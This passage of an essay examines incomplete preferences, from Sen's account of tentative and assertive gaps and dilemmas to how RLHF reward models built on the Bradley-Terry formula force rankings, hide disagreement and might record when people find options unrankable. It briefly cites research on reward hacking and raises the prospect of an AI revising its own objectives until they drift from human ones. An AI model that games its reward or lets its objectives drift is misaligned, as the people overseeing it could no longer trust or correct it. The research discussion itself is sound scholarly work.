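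A rule against accepting anything worse than a past option goes wrong when a gap turns out to be tentative. Suppose that after the project moves to B's town, the advisers discover that w is 0.7. The clinic there scores 7, and the smaller clinic in A's town scores 9. The government ought to move the project back, even though it will end up with less than it first planned, but the rule would forbid this.

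Remembering past choices is therefore enough only if it allows for changes based on new information or arguments. If the gap between the clinics is assertive, this exception will seldom apply, and the government can keep to its first choice. Lederman mentions that economists have used incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to stay with what they have. That tendency protects anyone who might otherwise drift through a series of unranked options. A government needs written records more than a person does, because its ministers change.

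### Dilemmas

Bellanca and Biggeri argue that Sen's rule overlooks the choices that matter most to people. They tell another version of the story, in which an exhausted donkey comes to a crossroads with oats in one direction and water in the other. It is too weak to reach both, so it will die of thirst if it eats and of hunger if it drinks. The donkey refuses to choose and waits to die. In Sen's version either haystack would have saved the donkey, but here it needs both the oats and the water to survive.

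Sen's rule does apply to this donkey. If it will die whatever it does, then going to the oats, going to the water and staying put may all be maximal, and the rule permits any of them. The rule doesn't narrow the choice further because no option would save the donkey.

Bellanca and Biggeri give a more difficult example, of a person living in Tibet. If she publicly accepts the Chinese government's rules, she has access to jobs, education and health care. If she openly declares herself a follower of the Dalai Lama, she loses much of this but keeps her integrity. This one choice determines most of the rest of her life. Bellanca and Biggeri call a choice a dilemma when a person can achieve one thing she values only by losing another and cannot rank the alternatives. They think Sen makes room for incompleteness in a way that hides such dilemmas.

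But Sen's own example, Ashraf's choice between saving Nineveh and saving the thousand people, meets both of their conditions. Ashraf is permitted to save either, but he may still find the choice hard and mourn what he did not save.

Jitendranath makes a related objection about *Sophie's Choice*. Sen's rule implies that Sophie has a justified choice, which Jitendranath finds hard to believe. But the alternative, that she acts without justification whichever child she saves, is surely harder to believe. Her situation is terrible because she will lose a child whatever she does, and Sen's rule is consistent with that.

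Bellanca and Biggeri are right that Sen's rule gives people very little guidance on how to choose among maximal options. The woman in Tibet would probably find it senseless to toss a coin. Bellanca and Biggeri think people in her position want a reason that expresses who they are, even when they cannot judge one life better than the other. Sen's rule allows such a reason. She can openly follow the Dalai Lama because she wants to be someone who does not hide her beliefs, without claiming that this makes it the better life. Once she has chosen, she has a strong reason not to keep changing her mind, since she could lose both her job and her integrity if she declares her beliefs and then recants.

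The kind of incompleteness she faced may matter to her long afterwards. If it was tentative, she may one day discover that the other life would have been better. If it was assertive, there is nothing of that kind to discover, but she may still grieve for what she gave up.

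## AI systems that could gather more preference data

The government's advisers can ask the public only a limited number of questions before they have to recommend a policy. An AI system can question thousands of people and question them again a week later. More questions may settle how to rank two options that are unranked because nobody has asked about them. But if people have thought hard about two options and found that they can't be ranked, more questions may only press them into an answer they do not believe.

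### Unknown pairs and incomparable pairs

Some computer scientists who study voting record these two situations with different symbols. *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2010) allows five entries for a voter's view of candidates A and B. The voter may prefer A, prefer B, find them equally good or find them incomparable. The fifth entry, "unknown", means that any of the other four could be true. A reader might call a biography and a novel incomparable because the standards for judging them are too different. A pair is unknown if the survey is unfinished or the voter keeps her view private.

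In *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009) assumed that every voter has a complete ranking but reveals only part of it. On that assumption, voters could fill every gap in the record by revealing the rest of their rankings.

The distinction between unknown and incomparable pairs resembles Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness, but a pair is unknown when the people running the survey don't know how a person ranks it, and tentative when the person hasn't finished working out how to rank it. If a voter ranked two candidates years ago and told nobody, the pair is unknown to the survey even though her ranking of it is complete. An "incomparable" pair may also be tentative. Pini and colleagues mention a buyer who does not want to compare a fast, expensive laptop with a slow, cheap one. After an hour working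 out what she needs the speed for, she might rank them easily. A survey should therefore record both whether anyone has asked a person about a pair and whether that person has finished thinking about it.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* divides methods for decisions with several criteria in a similar way. Some methods compare two points of view and declare a pair of options incomparable if the two views strongly disagree, so a gap can remain even when the person has fully described her preferences. Others consider every ranking consistent with what she has said so far, and place one option above another only if all of those rankings do. The gaps these methods leave come from a lack of knowledge, and in principle she could close them by saying more.

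Recording a pair as incomparable can end a survey that would otherwise continue. Pini and colleagues call a candidate a possible winner if some way of filling in the unknown pairs leaves no other candidate above it, and a necessary winner if every way of filling them in does. They recommend stopping a survey when the possible and necessary winners are the same.

Suppose an official ranks policy Q above policy R but has not said how P compares with either. P and Q are both possible winners and neither is a necessary winner, so it is worth asking her to compare them. If she prefers P to Q, P is the only winner. If she says they are incomparable, both become necessary winners and the survey can stop without asking her to compare P and R. A system that assumed she had a complete ranking could not record that the two are incomparable, so it would have to keep asking or pick an order for her.

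### Choosing between two answers

Many developers train chatbots by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of answers x and y, then

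chance of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen over the other. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same number to every score does not change these chances. Because every answer has a score, the model ranks every pair or treats it as a tie, regardless of what the people who made the choices thought.

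*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is one of several recent works to object that developers generally make people state a preference between two answers and do not let them say that the answers are incomparable. A fully rational person can then appear irrational, because her forced choices may not fit any single ranking.

Other developers let people decline to choose but then discard those cases. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes this as the practical workaround for systems that learn from an expert's comparisons. An expert may fail to compare two options because the request is ambiguous or the data are incomplete, and methods that discard the pair do not distinguish these cases from other kinds of incomparability. The discarded share can be large. *Building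 Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a fixed rule to compare legal answers on one criterion after another, and kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after removing ties. Those ties may well have been real, since the answers did equally well on every criterion in the rule.

The model still ranks a pair of answers after developers discard it. Suppose people choose x over a third answer, z, 80 per cent of the time, and choose y over z 70 per cent of the time. The formula then implies that they would choose x over y 63 per cent of the time, even if everyone who compared x with y had said that they could not rank them and the developers had deleted their replies.

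### What an even split can mean

If 500 out of 1,000 people choose x and the others choose y, the model gives x and y about the same score. The split has at least four possible explanations, and further questions could help distinguish them.

| Reason for the even split | What further questions would probably show |
|---|---|
| People find x and y equally good | A small improvement to x wins many of them over |
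| People lack relevant facts | Answers shift when they learn the facts |
| People have unsettled values | The same person's answers vary, and a small improvement to x has little effect |
| People disagree | Each person repeats her answer, but about half choose x and half choose y |

We can apply the small-improvement test to the formula. Suppose we improve x enough to raise its score by 0.2, so that the new version would beat the old one 55 per cent of the time. The model predicts that the new version will also beat y 55 per cent of the time. If people cannot weigh the merits of x against those of y, the new version may still beat y only about 50 per cent of the time.

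Disagreement between people could also explain a share that barely moves. If half the people favour x by 3 points and half favour y by 3 points, each group chooses its favourite 95 per cent of the time and the overall split is even. Raising x's score by 0.2 for everyone lifts its share only to about 51 per cent, because hardly anyone was close to changing sides. To distinguish disagreement from unsettled values, researchers have to question the same people more than once. They also need several hundred answers to tell 55 per cent from 50 per cent with any confidence.

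Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a system cannot determine from a holiday booking in Lisbon alone whether the traveller preferred Lisbon to Barcelona or picked it arbitrarily. Wang also notes that measuring how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options does not help, since ties and ignorance can also produce an even spread.

Forced answers can also mislead people about how much support a decision has. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes a person who found a comparison clear from one who felt torn over something important and one who thought it too trivial to matter. All three may press the same button and leave identical records, but their answers may not have the same moral authority. If 600 people out of 1,000 choose a hospital policy without hesitation, the hospital has a much better reason to adopt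 it than if most of those 600 were guessing.

### Uncertainty that more answers reduce

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from having too little data, and aleatoric if it comes from variation in the thing they are measuring. If ten people split evenly between x and y, the share of the population that would choose x could plausibly be from about 20 to 80 per cent. If 1,000 people split evenly, the plausible range is about 47 to 53 per cent. The larger survey removes nearly all the epistemic uncertainty about the share, but we are no better at predicting what the next person will choose.

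Developers have begun to build this distinction into reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out a common framework for models that give each answer a score with upper and lower bounds. The bounds represent epistemic uncertainty from limited training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement among several copies of a model to measure epistemic uncertainty, and variation among the people who rate the answers to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The system then gives less weight to a reward when either uncertainty is high.

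Epistemic uncertainty should not be equated with tentative gaps, or aleatoric uncertainty with assertive ones. Someone who asserts that two options are unrankable is not uncertain about how they compare. Also, although more answers to the same question will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, a different kind of data might. Suppose people split evenly over whether a clinic should open in the evening, but nearly everyone who works during the day says yes and nearly everyone else says no. People's working hours then predict their answers well. Similarly, a conflicted person may give steadier answers after a discussion, even though 1,000 more ratings from people like her would not have reduced the uncertainty.

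Wang proposes that an AI system could represent such a gap with several reward models, each giving slightly different weights to the objectives. As in Sen's range rule, the system would treat one option as better only if every model ranked it higher. With two models, for example, one might give a little more weight to Lisbon's low prices and the other a little more to Barcelona's architecture. If they ranked different cities higher, the system would report a hard choice.

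Both Singha and Wang therefore look for disagreement among a set of models, but Singha treats it as a sign of ignorance, while Wang assumes that no single set of weights is correct. As with the advisers' range of weights, it matters why the models differ. More data should bring them together if each has learned from a different sample of answers, but more data of the same kind will not if designers gave them different weights because all of those weights are defensible. A designer who does not record why the models differ will later be unable to tell whether the system should ask more questions.

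### Differences between people that nobody recorded

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that developers cannot learn everything they want to know from people's choices between two answers, however many choices they collect. The paper studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. In its example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students on low incomes. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

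An example with invented numbers shows why more answers would not help. Suppose that 80 of every 100 students lose 1 unit of welfare by reading about the grants and the other 20, who are poorer, gain 20 units each. The information then raises average welfare by 3.2 units per student. If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, average welfare would fall by 0.4 units. In both cases 80 students would vote against the information and 20 would vote for it, so the votes cannot show whether it does more good than harm. Calculating the averages also requires a welfare weight to compare different students' gains.

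Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that a reward model trained on such a mixed group ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that people choose an answer over each of the others. This can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 51 people rank three answers in the order x, y, z and 49 rank them y, z, x. A majority prefers x to y. But people choose y over x 49 per cent of the time and over z every time, so the average for y is 74.5 per cent. The average for x is 51 per cent, so the model ranks y first. Without z, x would have come first, so the developers' choice of which answers to show people can determine the ranking.

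Asking people to rank three answers instead of two provides some of the missing information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify the different types of people in a group, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. For example, half the people in one group might rank the answers x, y, z and the other half z, y, x, while in a second group all six possible orders are equally common. Both groups would split evenly on every pair, but full rankings would show that nobody in the first group puts y at the top, while a third of the second group does.

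Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that reward models should estimate a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on choices made by raters, some of whom had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, without giving the model that information. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard model preferred the harmful answer in 25 per cent of tests. A model that estimated the spread and judged each answer by its low end preferred the harmful answer in 13 per cent, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The improvement depended on using the low end, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it used average scores.

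This was good evidence that a system can detect conflict between raters and respond to it cautiously. But one cannot tell from a wide spread whether the raters disagree with one another or each of them is torn. The spread may persist even with unlimited data, which shows only that more data of the same kind will not remove it.

### When to stop asking

These results suggest a procedure for a system that can collect more preference data.

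1. Ask a question only if some possible answer would change the part of the ranking that the decision depends on.
2. Supply the facts that people say they are missing, and repeat the question later. Stop if their informed answers still leave the pair open.
3. Keep the whole range of weights that nobody has ruled out.
4. Report the gap and the most likely reason for it.
5. Name the person or body that will make the choice.

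Suppose the advisers think the weight w on group B's gains is between 1/2 and 2, and they use an AI system to question 200 citizens about it. The best policy is P if w is below 1 and Q if it is above 1. The system should ask whether people would approve a programme that takes one unit from group A to give one unit to group B, because this tests whether w is above 1. Asking whether w is nearer 1.7 or 1.9 would be pointless, since Q is best in both cases.

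In the first round, 104 people approve and 96 do not. Many ask how group B's illness affects what its members can do with money, and the system gives them the best evidence available. After two more rounds, 70 people have approved every time, 70 have refused every time, and 60 have changed their answers or said they cannot decide. The system stops and reports that Q ranks above R and that P and Q are unranked, partly because people disagree and partly because many are undecided. Ministers then choose between P and Q and have to defend the choice as their own.

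A reward model trained on the first round alone would have given Q a slightly higher score than P. A system that chose the policy with the highest score would then have chosen Q every time because of a majority of eight.

The system's report does not establish an assertive gap, because the citizens have not said that they find both policies defensible, and a better argument might still settle the matter.

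A stopping rule can wrongly treat a person's view as open or as settled. Suppose it treats her view as open if between four and six of her ten answers favour Q, and as settled otherwise. If she leans towards Q and chooses it 60 per cent of the time, the rule will wrongly treat her view as open 56 per cent of the time. If she has no leaning, the rule will wrongly treat her view as settled 34 per cent of the time. More answers would reduce both errors, but she will remember her earlier replies, so her fortieth answer will provide much less information than her first.

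Which error is worse depends on the decision. A music service that wrongly concludes someone has no preference between two songs can ask again later. A government that makes the same mistake about two dams may not get another chance, which is a reason to keep asking people before it decides. But building a dam because of a preference that people didn't have until the survey pressed them for one would be equally bad, so high stakes do not by themselves justify forcing an answer.

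It can also be hard to tell whether another answer could change the outcome. Pini and colleagues studied knockout contests in which some votes count for more than others. With four or more candidates, working out whether the remaining comparisons could change the winner is intractable in the worst case. The calculation is much easier if the survey collects a full ranking from one voter at a time. That may be a reason to ask people for full rankings even when the decision requires less.

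### The cost of another question

Twenty options form 190 pairs. If a person has a complete ranking without ties, 62 well-chosen comparisons are enough to discover it, because many answers follow from others. But if she finds all 20 options incomparable, no answer follows from the others, and confirming this requires asking about all 190 pairs. People with many gaps in their rankings therefore face the longest surveys, and they are also likely to find each question hardest.

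Systems that choose their own questions could make this worse. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies active learning to reward models, using the model fitted so far to decide which comparisons people should make next. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people choose x over y with probability p, the information gained from one comparison about the difference between their scores is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when people split evenly and 0.09 when they split nine to one. A system that used this measure alone would keep returning to the pairs people find hardest to rank, even after hundreds of answers had shown that the split was stable. It would do better to ask about pairs whose scores still have wide bounds.

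A questionnaire's design also affects how many gaps in people's preferences it records. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared several ways of asking for opinions. Among the designs that showed people a list of options, participants reported incomplete preferences significantly more often if they had no way to express indifference. Some of the gaps recorded without that option are therefore probably ties. People also took longer over each decision when they had more answers to choose from, so a more accurate questionnaire takes more of their time.

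Wang doubts that an "incommensurable" button would work, because most people do not know the concept and could not reliably distinguish it from uncertainty or indifference. Asking only experts would avoid this problem, but their answers would not represent the public. This is a good objection to using the word "incommensurable" but a weaker one to asking about the concept, since participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment seldom confused gaps with ties, and a survey could ask people in ordinary language what, if anything, would help them decide.

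Better questions may require more personal information. Researchers can find an even split from anonymous votes, but they must link each person's answers over time to tell whether people disagree with each other or have unsettled values. Someone willing to vote once on hospital funding may not want a permanent record of her moral hesitations. If she refuses to answer, her view is unknown, and the system should not record the options as incomparable for her or guess her view from her other answers.

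A survey can also create the preference it records. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On their account, a person evaluates the options in several respects, combines these evaluations if she can, and then decides. One of their examples is a person who could stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If a survey makes her choose, she may combine the two values for the first time to answer it.

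The result may be a sincere preference, but the survey did not discover it. A survey can influence answers quite directly. In a study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared the movements of simulated robots by pressing an arrow key. They could press the space bar if two movements seemed equal, but were instructed to avoid this. The screen also displayed each robot's total reward to help them when they could not tell which movement was better. An answer based on that number is weak evidence of how the movements looked to the volunteer.

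One safeguard is to put the same question to a new group. If people who have answered five times mostly favour Q, while equally well-informed people answering for the first time split evenly, the repetition has probably changed people's views. It may have made them think, which would be welcome, or made them want to appear consistent.

### Proposals for AI design

Researchers disagree about what an AI system should do with a gap that remains. Chang wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that people had so far treated giving AI human values as a problem of uncertainty, as if understanding our values better would solve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, proposes that a machine should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. This is sensible for tentative gaps, but an assertive gap has no hidden ranking to learn.

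Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, call the first situation normative uncertainty and contrast it with normative indeterminacy, in which the people affected by a system have not yet agreed on any standard for it. They think developers should identify indeterminate cases early, arrange for the people affected to deliberate, and leave room for dissent after the system is in use, rather than settle these cases on other people's behalf. An objection to the whole design, for example, may be more useful feedback than many ratings of the system's outputs.

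Normative indeterminacy can exist without assertive incompleteness. A town that has never discussed how an AI system should allocate social housing has no standard, but it might agree on one after a few public meetings. Its gap is tentative, even though no machine could close it by observing the residents. Dobbe and colleagues are therefore right that some gaps require deliberation instead of more data, but they do not show that any gaps would remain after deliberation.

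Chang believes that some gaps would remain even with more preference data, because options can be on a par. Her *Human in the Loop!* proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and refer them to people. People can then resolve the choice by committing to one of the options. In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value, and that acting on the distortion at scale amounts to misalignment.

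Chang distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness by saying that the options themselves never permit us to toss a coin in a hard choice, but always do in the other three cases. Both claims seem too strong. A doctor who is unsure which of two drugs is safe should look it up before tossing a coin. And if a traveller cannot rank Lisbon and Barcelona, tossing a coin seems a good way to choose, as Wang points out. Whether an AI system should refer a choice to a person probably depends more on what is at stake for that person than on whether the options are on a par.

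Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that developers who use a single score assume people can always trade one value off against another. They suggest alternatives, such as giving each option an interval of scores, to make hard choices visible. More fundamentally, they want each AI system to follow standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A general assistant, for example, would follow the standards of a good assistant.

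Wang replies that these standards can conflict too, and that preference data are plentiful and less dependent on experts. The first point is true but does not seem decisive, because a standard can specify how to handle options it does not rank. A good human assistant who cannot tell which of two jobs would be better for her employer describes both and lets him choose. An AI assistant could follow the same rule even if its designers never agreed on how to weigh salary against free time.

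### Systems that have to act anyway

A self-driving car cannot stop in traffic to ask its passenger how to divide a small risk between a cyclist and a pedestrian. Wang accepts that a car would defeat its purpose and be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to a human, and thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and some uses of AI in medicine and war. This is the most serious practical objection to the proposals of Chang and of Dobbe and colleagues.

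A system needs a rule for acting, but it does not follow that it needs a complete ranking. People can choose the rule before anyone uses the system. Wang explains that engineers commonly tune a car's weights for safety, comfort and progress by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible view of how to distribute risk. The engineers, like the government's advisers, could publish the range of weights they considered, and a regulator could then choose which ones the car will use.

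Wang describes a similar study that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Some saved more lives, while others gave patients in different regions more equal access. The researchers ruled out every policy that was worse than another in all respects, and left the choice among the rest to the people responsible for organ policy. Once those people have chosen a policy, a computer can rank patients within seconds whenever a liver becomes available, even if no policy was uniquely correct.

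The AI system could also resolve the choice itself by revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do when they commit to a career. Wang thinks no existing system can do this the way people do, and that building one could be dangerous because its objectives might drift from ours. We may also want to reserve some choices between values for people, however capable the system is.

Whatever rule the system follows, its records should distinguish choices it made because one option was better from choices it made only because it had to act. If a car brakes for the cyclist under a rule that the regulator adopted for unranked cases, the log should show this. Otherwise, if developers later use the log to train the next reward model, that model will learn a preference that nobody had.
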